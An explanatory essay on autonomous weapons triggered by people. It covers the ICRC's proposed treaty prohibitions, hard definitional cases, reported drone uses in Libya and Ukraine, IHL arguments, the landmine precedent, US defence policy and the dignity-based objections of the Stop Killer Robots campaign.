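# Sensor-triggered autonomous weapons that target people and the campaign to ban them

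## How sensor-triggered weapons work and what the ICRC wants banned

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Most such weapons in service strike objects, such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one designed or used to apply force to people directly. On 12 May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons by treaty. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigning organisations, also calls for such a ban.

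The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation, founded in 1863, that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. It has also long helped prepare international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which limits whom and what warring parties may attack and how. Under the IHL rule of distinction, parties may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. IHL also protects anyone hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. Since 2016 the talks have taken place in a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

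### From activation to strike

A person launches a sensor-triggered weapon or switches it on, and its sensors then take readings of the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper, lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight and acoustic or electromagnetic signals among the things such sensors measure. Software, or a mechanical part in simple devices, compares the readings with a target profile, which is a set of sensor readings that represents a type of target. The profile of a military vehicle might combine its shape, infrared signature, speed and direction of travel. When the readings match the profile, the weapon applies force without anyone first confirming the match.

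One example of a sensor-triggered weapon is a loitering munition that attacks radars. This small armed aircraft circles over an area until it finds a target. Its crew launches it towards a stretch of front where they expect enemy radars. If its receiver picks up radio emissions that match the stored pattern for a certain type of radar, the aircraft dives at the source. The crew knows the area, the flying time and the type of radar, but not which radar will trigger the strike, exactly when or where it will happen, or who will be standing beside the radar.

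The ICRC (2021) says this gap in the user's knowledge separates autonomous weapons from all others. Its test is whether a person chooses the specific target. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone makes that choice, but the crew of the loitering munition chose only a category of target and let the sensors select the specific one.

A target profile is a proxy for a lawful target, so a strike can go wrong even when every component works. Sensors may misread an object, but even an exact match may be unlawful to attack, because a protected object can give the same readings as a military one. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, his speech launching the ICRC's 2021 position, then-president Peter Maurer described a weapon whose profile of a troop transport also fits civilian buses. It could keep striking buses over a wide area, and its user would have no way to switch it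 off.

Sensor-triggered weapons do not require artificial intelligence. A soldier activates an anti-personnel mine by burying and arming it. The pressure plate is the sensor, and the target profile is a weight above some threshold. The mine explodes when a foot supplies that weight, perhaps years after the soldier has left. The ICRC therefore counts mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine that a soldier detonates by command is not one, because a person chooses when it explodes. AI allows the profile to be something more specific than a weight, such as a face matched by a camera with image-recognition software. It also makes the weapon harder to predict, because users often cannot trace how a trained model arrives at a match, and some systems could keep changing their targeting parameters during use.

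Armed forces want such weapons because they react faster than a human operator, can deny an area to the enemy without soldiers present, and let a small crew field many at once. They also keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, which largely explains the interest in them in Ukraine. Some proponents claim they are more precise. The ICRC rejects this, arguing that the user of an autonomous weapon knows less about the eventual target than the user of a remote-controlled one. The two sides partly mean different things by precision, since a munition can hit within a metre of the vehicle it matched even when that vehicle is the wrong one.

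### The position of 12 May 2021

The ICRC first raised its concerns in public in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on international limits. Until 2021 it left open whether those limits should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices. The new position settled the matter in favour of binding law, and it was more specific about content. The ICRC recommended that states:

1. prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects;
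2. prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those "designed or used to apply force against persons";
3. restrict all other autonomous weapons, through limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, together with requirements for human supervision and timely deactivation.

For example, the ICRC suggested limiting the targets of these other weapons to military objectives by nature, which are objects that are military in themselves, such as a missile, tank, military radar or warship. It also suggested limiting the situations in which they are used, for example to places where no civilians are present. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and restrictions the two-tier approach.

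A weapon can fall under one prohibition without falling under the other. The ICRC would prohibit a gun that fires at any human-sized source of heat inside a fence, even if it were perfectly predictable, because it is an anti-personnel weapon. It would also prohibit a drone that targets only tanks if the drone's software changed its own targeting criteria in flight, because that would make it unpredictable. The ICRC opposes anti-personnel autonomous weapons partly on the ethical ground that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies, and partly on the legal ground that a stored profile cannot reliably capture the signs that a person is a civilian or hors de combat.

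The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, states that the organization does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons. Maurer had already named tanks and incoming missiles as targets that such weapons could still be allowed to attack. He added that the recommendations left armed forces free to use new digital technology in other ways, such as making weapons more precise or supporting human decisions.

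Outside experts saw the shift as significant because it came from the ICRC. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Frank Sauer of the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich called the announcement "potentially game-changing" and recalled how much the ICRC's stance had affected the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security expected the announcement to influence many states. If the recommendations gained support, he expected the debate to shift to what their terms meant.

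### From the aim of the force to its trigger

In August 2026, the ICRC offered states treaty language to replace the term "against persons". Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons that people set off. The prohibition covers weapons designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The group's own draft at that point did not prohibit targeting people.

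The 2021 wording classifies a weapon by what its force is aimed at, and the 2026 wording by what triggers it. An inspector can more easily establish the trigger, using the sensors and the stored profile. The manufacturer of a drone that homes in on rifles could argue under the 2021 wording that the drone applies force to objects. That defence looks weaker under the 2026 wording, because a rifle moving at walking pace about a metre above the ground is, for practical purposes, a representation of a soldier.

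The 2026 clause is also narrower in that it mentions only developing and using anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* of March 2024, the source of the clause's key phrases, also covered producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining and transferring them. Read literally, the 2026 clause would let a state buy these weapons from abroad and stockpile them.

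### Hard cases

An autonomous munition triggered by the shape and heat of a crewed tank will probably kill the people inside. Neither wording of the prohibition covers it, however, because the target profile represents a vehicle, and the ICRC lists tanks among military objectives by nature. The proposed ban therefore depends on what triggers the weapon, not on whether it kills people. This is slightly at odds with the ICRC's own ethical argument, since the ICRC says its concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people. It defends the distinction by saying that those concerns are most acute where people are the target.

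Sentry guns are harder to classify. In 2021 the ICRC noted that guns at certain borders and military bases already selected human targets autonomously, but that, to its knowledge, a user still had to authorise the force by remote control. This requirement keeps them outside the definition. A software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would let the same gun fire without that authorisation, and commercial developers had already offered versions that do. The gun would then be an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, though its hardware would look the same. For this reason, Article 36 (2024), a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons, argues that "autonomous weapons systems" should refer to systems or processes, not physical objects.

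Human approval can also be a formality. In its 2024 submission, the ICRC proposed to disregard human inputs that "do not materially affect" the selection or engagement of targets. A guard who presses a button at every prompt, with no picture and two seconds to respond, arguably has no material effect. But the ICRC didn't define what counts as material, so a state that wanted to keep its sentry guns could argue that its guards' input qualifies. The ICRC also suggested that a treaty's restrictions might not apply to weapons with both manual and autonomous modes when they are used manually. It suggested no such exemption from the prohibitions, which cover weapons designed to fire at people autonomously, even if soldiers leave that mode switched off.

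A drone that keeps following a person its operator chose is not an autonomous weapon under the definition in the ICRC's 2025 paper. The paper excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target because a human has already picked the target and the machine only tracks it. The operator remains bound by IHL if the person surrenders during the drone's last seconds of flight. The drone would meet the definition if it lost its target behind a building and then acquired the next person who looked similar, because its sensors, not the operator, would have selected that person.

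An operator who sends a drone to find one face has again named an individual, but here does not see that person at launch and does not know where or when the strike will happen, or whether the drone will select a lookalike. The ICRC lists armed quadcopters with facial recognition among the systems that could become autonomous weapons. But its definitions refer to a "generalized" target profile and a user who does not choose the specific target, and a stored face fits neither description well. The phrase "one or more persons" in the 2026 clause suggests that such drones would be prohibited. Since the clause applies only to weapons that already meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, a careful drafter would state expressly that the prohibition covers them.

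Whether the proposed ban would cover an anti-vehicle mine that a pedestrian can set off depends on how one reads "designed". Under the 2021 wording, the ban would not cover the mine unless someone used it against people, because the maker meant it for vehicles. Under the 2026 wording, a fuse sensitive enough to respond to a footstep might count as designed to be triggered by a person's contact, whatever the maker intended. But if "designed" refers only to purpose, then only the manner of use would matter, such as laying the mine on a footpath. The ICRC has not said which reading it prefers.

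The proposal does not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person decides whether to attack, but it would apply if an army connected that software to a weapon that fires automatically on its recommendations. The ICRC's account of future autonomous weapons expressly includes networks in which identification software triggers a separate weapon, so an army cannot avoid the definition by splitting identification and firing between two machines.

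### What is in use, and what people allege

In 2021 the ICRC knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use except landmines. The other autonomous weapons it knew of were air defences on ships and at bases, active protection systems on tanks that shoot down incoming munitions, loitering weapons used against radars and possibly vehicles, and certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions. Most were in autonomous mode only briefly, many were fixed in place, and almost all had a human supervisor who could intervene. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC still described autonomous weapons as being used against objects rather than people, and gave this as a reason to act before anti-personnel systems appear.

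The best-known challenge to that description came earlier, in March 2021, when the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya reported that armed drones and autonomous weapons had pursued retreating fighters. The panel gave the example of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone that it said could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed after selecting the target itself, so its report is evidence that the drone had this capability and was deployed, but does not establish what happened in any particular strike. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC cites the passage only as a sign of a trend towards "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions.

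Evidence from Ukraine is more detailed, but much of it is about other kinds of weapons. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, both armies had until then used machine vision at scale only to guide the final approach after an operator had chosen the target, which is called lock-on. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes groups of Ukrainian drones, used against soldiers and other targets, that coordinate which drone attacks first and when. This coordination does not make them autonomous weapons if a human has picked the targets.

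Russia appears to have gone further. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for communicating with an operator and enough onboard computing power to run recognition software. CSIS also reports that the drones have selected targets independently in combat. These findings support the view that the V2U is autonomous, but they do not establish that its target profile represents people.

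The best-documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone to the station and that it used AI to select its final target. Investigators concluded this from the missing antennas, a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted code that showed which objects the system could recognise. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs. The account comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

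The drone's software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks, and the drone missed them because it failed to get around a building. So even if every detail is right, this was not an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, and neither wording of the ICRC's anti-personnel clause would have covered it. A second clause that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would have covered it, because that clause limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and a petrol station's propane tanks are not.

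Only one reported case from Ukraine clearly fits the anti-personnel category, and its only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he claims that around mid-2024 ten drones in a "Terminator mode" cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he says of the drone that "everything it sees will be killed", and that his company has not repeated the trial. Kyiv has not confirmed his claim. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, though officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen the rule.

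Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has an interest in their reputation. He also says the drones sent back no video, so it is unclear how anyone could verify what they hit. Small Wars Journal says that such weapons, with little or no data link, may leave no operator logs or footage. The lack of a confirmed case therefore supports the ICRC's account of current practice less than it did in 2021, when nearly every known system had a supervisor watching it.

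## Whether weapons that target people can obey the laws of war

The ICRC's legal argument against anti-personnel autonomous weapons concerns what users can know when they switch the weapons on. The ICRC's 2025 paper sets out the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. A person must judge whether each attack is lawful.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon must make that judgement at activation, for every strike that could follow.
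3. Whether an attacker may strike someone depends on that person's conduct, intent and situation, and the answer can change within seconds.
4. A target profile cannot capture these things.
5. It is therefore hard to envisage realistic combat in which people could use such weapons against other people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

### Judging a strike before it happens

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, addresses some of its rules to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC concludes that soldiers and commanders must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks. In 2019 the GGE agreed that human judgement is essential for the use of these weapons to comply with IHL. Governments disagree about when a person must exercise that judgement and how specific it must be.

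Hours may pass between the last human decision and an autonomous weapon's strike, whereas a soldier with a rifle fires seconds after judging the target. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at activation or only when the sensors select a target. It argues that the attack begins at activation, because nobody makes a decision about targets after that point. It also cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, the user must be satisfied in advance that any strike would be lawful, anywhere in the weapon's area and for as long as it operates, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

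That is feasible for a weapon that hunts warships far from shipping lanes, because an enemy warship generally remains a lawful target whatever its crew is doing. A person's legal status is less stable, because combatants gain protection once they are hors de combat and civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Protocol I requires the attacker to presume they are.

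The ICRC gives examples of how little a sensor can detect about whether a person is a lawful target. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards enemy lines for medical care.

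Some of these examples are stronger than others. Neither a sensor nor a guard watching the thief run can detect his motive, but the guard could follow him, shout a warning or decide that the doubt is too great to shoot. Lowering a rifle looks different from raising it within a second or two, so a good camera and well-trained software might be able to tell them apart. The claim about target profiles is therefore partly a prediction about technology. The ICRC words it as one, calling a generalised profile "unlikely to be able to account for" all the signals that a person is protected.

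Its conclusion also leaves open the possibility that some uses would be legal, so a critic could answer it by describing a realistic situation in which the risk is low. A collection of 43 scenarios from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) would help. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces the scenarios, which are set on land, at sea and in the air, each with a detailed list of legal questions. UNIDIR deliberately left the questions unanswered, but governments could use the collection to state which uses they consider lawful.

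### A worked example

Suppose a small town has 1,000 people in it, including 50 enemy fighters whom an attacker may lawfully target. An army releases a swarm of drones whose target profile matches 90% of the fighters and 2% of everyone else. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the swarm encounters each person once and strikes whenever the profile matches. The first row of the table gives the result, and the other rows change one or more of the assumptions.

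| Invented case | Lawful targets struck | Protected people struck | Share of strikes that hit protected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters, 950 civilians, 2% false matches | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 500 fighters, 500 civilians, 2% false matches | 450 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 fighters, 950 civilians, 0.25% false matches | 45 | about 2 | 5% |
| No civilians; 40 soldiers fighting, 10 wounded or surrendering | 36 | 9 | 20% |

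A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-match rate of 2% for a swarm that hits protected people in almost a third of its strikes. That share is far lower where half the people present are fighters. It therefore depends on who is present, and the user has to estimate that at activation for the whole period of operation. This supports the ICRC's insistence on context, but better engineering also helps a great deal, as the third row shows.

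International humanitarian law does not set an acceptable percentage of strikes that hit protected people. It judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so not every honest mistake by a soldier is a violation. But a commander who expects 19 of 64 strikes to hit protected people can hardly call those strikes honest mistakes.

In the last row, the swarm attacks a trench that holds only enemy soldiers and no civilians. Ten of the soldiers are wounded or trying to surrender. Because the profile consists of human shape and body heat, it matches them as readily as the others, and one strike in five hits someone hors de combat. The proportion may rise during the attack, because a soldier wounded by one drone becomes a protected person whom the next drone can strike.

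A designer could program the drones to spare anyone who lies still or raises their hands. But healthy soldiers also lie still when they take cover, and the enemy would soon learn which gestures stop an attack. The army using the drones would have to choose between letting many targets escape and weakening the rule. Human soldiers face the same deception, but they can wait, call out or take prisoners. A drone that destroys itself when it attacks can at most wait until its battery runs out.

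The ICRC connects this problem to the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that no one will be left alive. It argues that an army may violate this ban by using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless person. The danger is greatest when the weapons are used in swarms or otherwise on a large scale, because repeated strikes on people already hors de combat could leave no survivors.

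The ICRC's argument is much stronger against long, unsupervised attacks than against a weapon that is active for thirty seconds. Armies lawfully shell trenches, even though an artillery shell cannot accept a surrender either. But a gunner chooses a place and a moment using current information, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A swarm might keep attacking the same trench for an hour after the defenders gave up. Taken alone, the argument would justify a strict time limit, which the ICRC proposes only for autonomous weapons that target objects.

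### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire until a threat is clear, even if that means losing the robot. It also does not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge. In support, Arkin cited a 2006 US military survey in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants should receive dignity and respect. He was describing future machines in narrow roles, and he favoured a moratorium until they could meet that standard.

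If Arkin is right, the 19 protected people in the example do not settle the matter, because frightened infantry clearing the same town might have shot more. In 2021 the ICRC responded to this kind of argument by rejecting the comparison between humans and machines. People are responsible for attacks whether or not the weapon is autonomous, so the ICRC compares people who choose their specific targets with people who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. It adds that autonomous weapons make it even harder for people to anticipate and limit the effects of their attacks.

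The ICRC is right about the comparison. Most of the advantages that Arkin describes come from removing the soldier from danger, and a remote-controlled drone does that too. Its operator can also choose the target and use recognition software as a second check. Where remote control is available, autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with remote-controlled ones rather than with frightened infantrymen.

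The claim that autonomous weapons make matters worse is less well supported, because the ICRC gives no figures for it. A user who knows less about the eventual target will find errors harder to foresee, but there won't necessarily be more of them. Tired operators with poor video also misidentify people. And if jamming makes remote control impossible, the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone may be a mortar barrage, which could kill more bystanders than a drone with good recognition software.

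The IHL rules on precautions in attack can support either side. The ICRC notes that they may require a commander to choose a non-autonomous weapon if that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm by letting someone intervene before the strike. By the same reasoning, they could favour the autonomous weapon over the mortar if it would harm fewer civilians. Neither Arkin nor the ICRC can settle this with combat data, because there are too few confirmed uses against people to measure an error rate.

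### Empty battlefields and fenced perimeters

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of armed conflict, argued in a 2013 reply to campaigners that a weapon is not unlawful in itself just because some uses of it would be. He said that in a place without civilians, such as a remote desert, an army could lawfully use even a system that cannot tell civilians from fighters. This answers the part of the ICRC's argument that concerns civilians, but it does not address the ten soldiers in the trench who are wounded or trying to surrender.

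The ICRC's argument is harder to make against defensive sentry guns, because an army can put up a fence and warning signs, keep a supervisor on duty and activate the gun only during an attack. The ICRC says that barriers, short periods of operation and constant supervision reduce the risks of existing autonomous weapons. A fence makes civilians less likely to enter, but someone who climbs over it might still be an enemy deserter hoping to surrender or a parent leading children away from the fighting.

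If a supervisor is already watching the screen, requiring approval for each shot adds only a few seconds. Those seconds matter most in a mass assault, when many people cross the fence at once and nearly all of them are combatants. Letting a gun fire autonomously for a minute or two then, with someone ready to stop it, seems realistic and carries a fairly low risk of violations. The ICRC's conclusion is persuasive for towns, long operations and unsupervised swarms, but it does not cover every case.

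### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt objected that if some uses are lawful, a ban would prohibit them along with the unlawful uses, which IHL already forbids. The United States argued similarly in its submissions to the GGE, saying that existing law was adequate and that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties.

The ICRC agrees that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already stop many unacceptable systems. But it notes that governments disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so a system that fails one country's review may pass another's. A treaty would give developers and users a common rule. The ICRC also argues that when states have negotiated weapons treaties, they have weighed a weapon's military usefulness against its humanitarian, legal and ethical risks, and have sometimes prohibited weapons that soldiers could occasionally use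 lawfully.

This is a good answer, but supporters who give it concede that the ban would go further than existing law. They then have to show that a simple prohibition would prevent more harm than case-by-case judgements, which armies make under pressure and outsiders can rarely check. A ban seems to rule out few lawful uses, although those would matter a great deal to an outnumbered defender.

### The landmine precedent

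The ICRC presents the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention as a precedent for prohibiting weapons that their victims trigger. The convention defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine that is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and will incapacitate, injure or kill. Its parties may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer such mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined areas within ten, though they can request more time for clearance. The convention does not cover mines that soldiers detonate by command or mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

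The history behind the convention supports the ICRC's argument. The ICRC recounts that states restricted landmines in a CCW protocol of 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 by requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. An overwhelming majority of states then decided that such precautions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them the following year. Anyone who proposes fences and supervision instead of a ban on autonomous sentry guns has to explain why they would work better for guns than they did for mines. One possible reason is that a supervisor can switch off a gun, whereas soldiers often cannot find the mines they laid.

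The analogy with landmines is weakest on sensors. A pressure plate responds the same way to a soldier and to a child heavy enough to set it off, while a camera with trained software could distinguish at least some civilians from fighters. Mines also did much of their harm because they stayed active for decades, whereas a drone's battery lasts for hours at most.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single "target object" and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. States therefore accepted more discriminating sensors as part of the reason for leaving a weapon outside a ban. However, the ICRC cites legal commentators who read "object" to mean vehicles and equipment. On that reading, the exemption is a precedent for allowing sensors to select tanks, but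 not people.

Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it. Ukraine has said it is suspending its obligations, though other parties dispute that the convention allows this. The withdrawing governments say they will still respect IHL. In effect, they have adopted Schmitt's position that responsible armies can use such weapons within the general rules.

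The withdrawals weaken the hope that a ban will hold when its members feel threatened, but not the ICRC's legal reasoning, since mines are no better at recognising civilians than they were in 1997. States on Russia's border want to hold long frontiers with few soldiers, which is also a reason to want autonomous weapons. The ICRC says anti-personnel mines have survived because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do, and concludes that states should ban weapons before armies field them. States did this with blinding lasers in 1995. An early ban is easier to accept because nobody has to disarm, but it may not be much harder to leave than a later one. Finland had already destroyed about a million mines when it decided it needed them again.

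### US policy on human targets

The United States never joined the mine ban, and its published policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, generally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks. These exemptions cover only weapons used against "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a weapon that targets people does not qualify for them.

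An autonomous sentry gun that fires at people needs senior approval, while a supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at the same base may not need it. This difference doesn't apply to offensive weapons, so an autonomous drone that attacks tanks needs the same approval as one that attacks soldiers.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly excluded "selecting humans as targets" from its exemption for defensive weapons. The 2023 text excludes it implicitly, by mentioning only materiel. In an interview with Breaking Defense (2023), Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University likewise read the new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles as covering equipment but not personnel.

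The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need, which weakens it as a safeguard. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Department of Defense to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. The 2012 directive barred waivers of the legal review. The department removed that bar from the waiver clause in 2023, but a separate provision still requires legal reviews when the armed forces acquire or modify autonomous weapons.

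The directive does not apply to mines. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which may strike people if an operator has selected them individually or as a specific group. A general class of targets does not count as a specific group, so an operator could not avoid the senior review by selecting "enemy soldiers" and letting the sensors find them.

These rules may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that they were last updated in January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. CSIS wants the new definition to include software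 that selects targets and directs other weapons. That would bring more systems under the directive, but weapons that target people would still be treated separately only if the exemptions remained limited to materiel targets.

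## The ethical and social objections of the Stop Killer Robots campaign

The legal argument for a ban weakens as recognition software improves, and it does not cover every use. Stop Killer Robots adds an ethical objection that would hold even if these weapons never struck a protected person. It also warns of social harms, including some outside war, such as police using the weapons on crowds.

### The campaign and its demands

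A group of non-governmental organisations formed the campaign in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. It now has more than 300 members in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee, as do Amnesty International and Article 36.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' central demand did not originally depend on the target. In its *Statement on Options for Future Work*, delivered at a CCW meeting in March 2019, the campaign asked states to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", which covers attacks on radars as well as attacks on people.

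The focus on people came largely from Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note that Maya Brehm wrote for a CCW meeting that November. She argued that autonomous weapons might kill the wrong people, that attempts to reduce this risk might erode people's existing protection, and that killing by algorithm could be wrong even when the victim is a lawful target. The ICRC had already suggested, in a passage Brehm quoted, that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and a German army paper had singled them out a month before. The German paper suggested that banning a narrow class of lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough, but Brehm insisted that it would not.

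The campaign's current demands combine the two approaches. Stop Killer Robots' policy brief *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or do not allow meaningful human control, and obliges states to keep all others under such control. Meaningful human control requires operators to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough, and to limit its targets, area and time of operation enough, for it to do what they lawfully intend.

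This list is close to the ICRC's, and both would ban weapons that target people. The campaign's second prohibition covers weapons without meaningful human control, while the ICRC's covers unpredictable weapons. For example, a drone might hunt military trucks across a province for a month, with software that works exactly as designed. The campaign could say that nobody meaningfully controls it and that the treaty should ban it. The ICRC would more naturally limit the area and duration of its use, unless its effects had become unpredictable. "Meaningful" is no easier to define than the ICRC's "materially affect", so a lot would depend on the detailed rules.

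### The argument from dignity

Campaigners have a tactical reason to go beyond the laws of war. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, warns that an argument based on distinction implies that armies may use these weapons against combatants as long as civilians remain unharmed. Better technology could also answer it. The authors prefer the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. The argument for that principle runs roughly as follows:

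1. The weapon's sensors turn a person into a set of measurements, and the weapon strikes if they fit its target profile.
2. Nobody deliberates about that person's death when it happens.
3. Every person has inherent worth, and killing someone without considering it denies their dignity.
4. A human attacker might spare the person out of mercy, but the weapon cannot.
5. Autonomous weapons should therefore not target people, even lawful targets, and even if the weapons make no mistakes.

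This argument begins with what the campaign calls "digital dehumanisation". Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines it as the process of reducing humans to data and then using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. The term covers far more than weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) compares an autonomous weapon with software that identifies a face for arrest, and the definition would also fit an algorithm that refuses someone a loan.

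This breadth helps the campaign find allies, but it does not explain what sets these weapons apart. An officer who approves a software-generated list of targets also acts on data about people, and the proposed ban would not stop him. The argument therefore has to rest on the lack of human deliberation rather than on the use of data.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that a human being must deliberate and decide whether to use lethal force, and must bear the moral burden of each life lost. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic build on his work in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). They argue that a machine cannot value a life or understand the loss of one, and that its designers reduce possible victims to data long before anyone's life is at stake.

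### Shells, mines and missiles

Other weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Artillery crews rarely know who is in the trench they are shelling, and a missile crew may be hundreds of kilometres from the barracks it destroys. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that supporters of a ban need to identify a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with human dignity. Killing people without considering them as individuals is not such a property, because artillery does it too.

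The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban, agrees in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons offend dignity, but says that other weapons do too and that people disagree about what dignity means. She is more persuaded by the argument that machines lack the understanding to apply the laws of war.

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) is more sceptical of the dignity objection. By Sharkey's account, he ties dignity to a few basic individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated, and denies that death by machine is demeaning in itself. He accepts that living under autonomous weapons could cause civilians enough dread to violate their dignity, but remote-controlled drones can cause such dread too.

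It is also unclear why a victim should care whether an operator or a computer selected him. A soldier hit by a drone usually cannot tell which it was, and he has more reason to care whether he dies slowly. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that a precise weapon that kills at once might offend dignity less than older weapons that killed people slowly.

Maciej Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, objects to making the lawfulness of killing depend on the killer's state of mind. If soldiers had to appreciate the value of each life before taking it, he says, very few in history would have met the requirement, and nobody could check whether they had. In his view, combatants have a right to be treated in certain ways, but not to have their enemies think of them in a certain way. He also responds to an analogy from Duncan Purves and colleagues, who argue that it would be wrong to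 send a sociopath into combat even if he obeyed every rule. Zając replies that we object to the sociopath because we could never be sure he would keep obeying.

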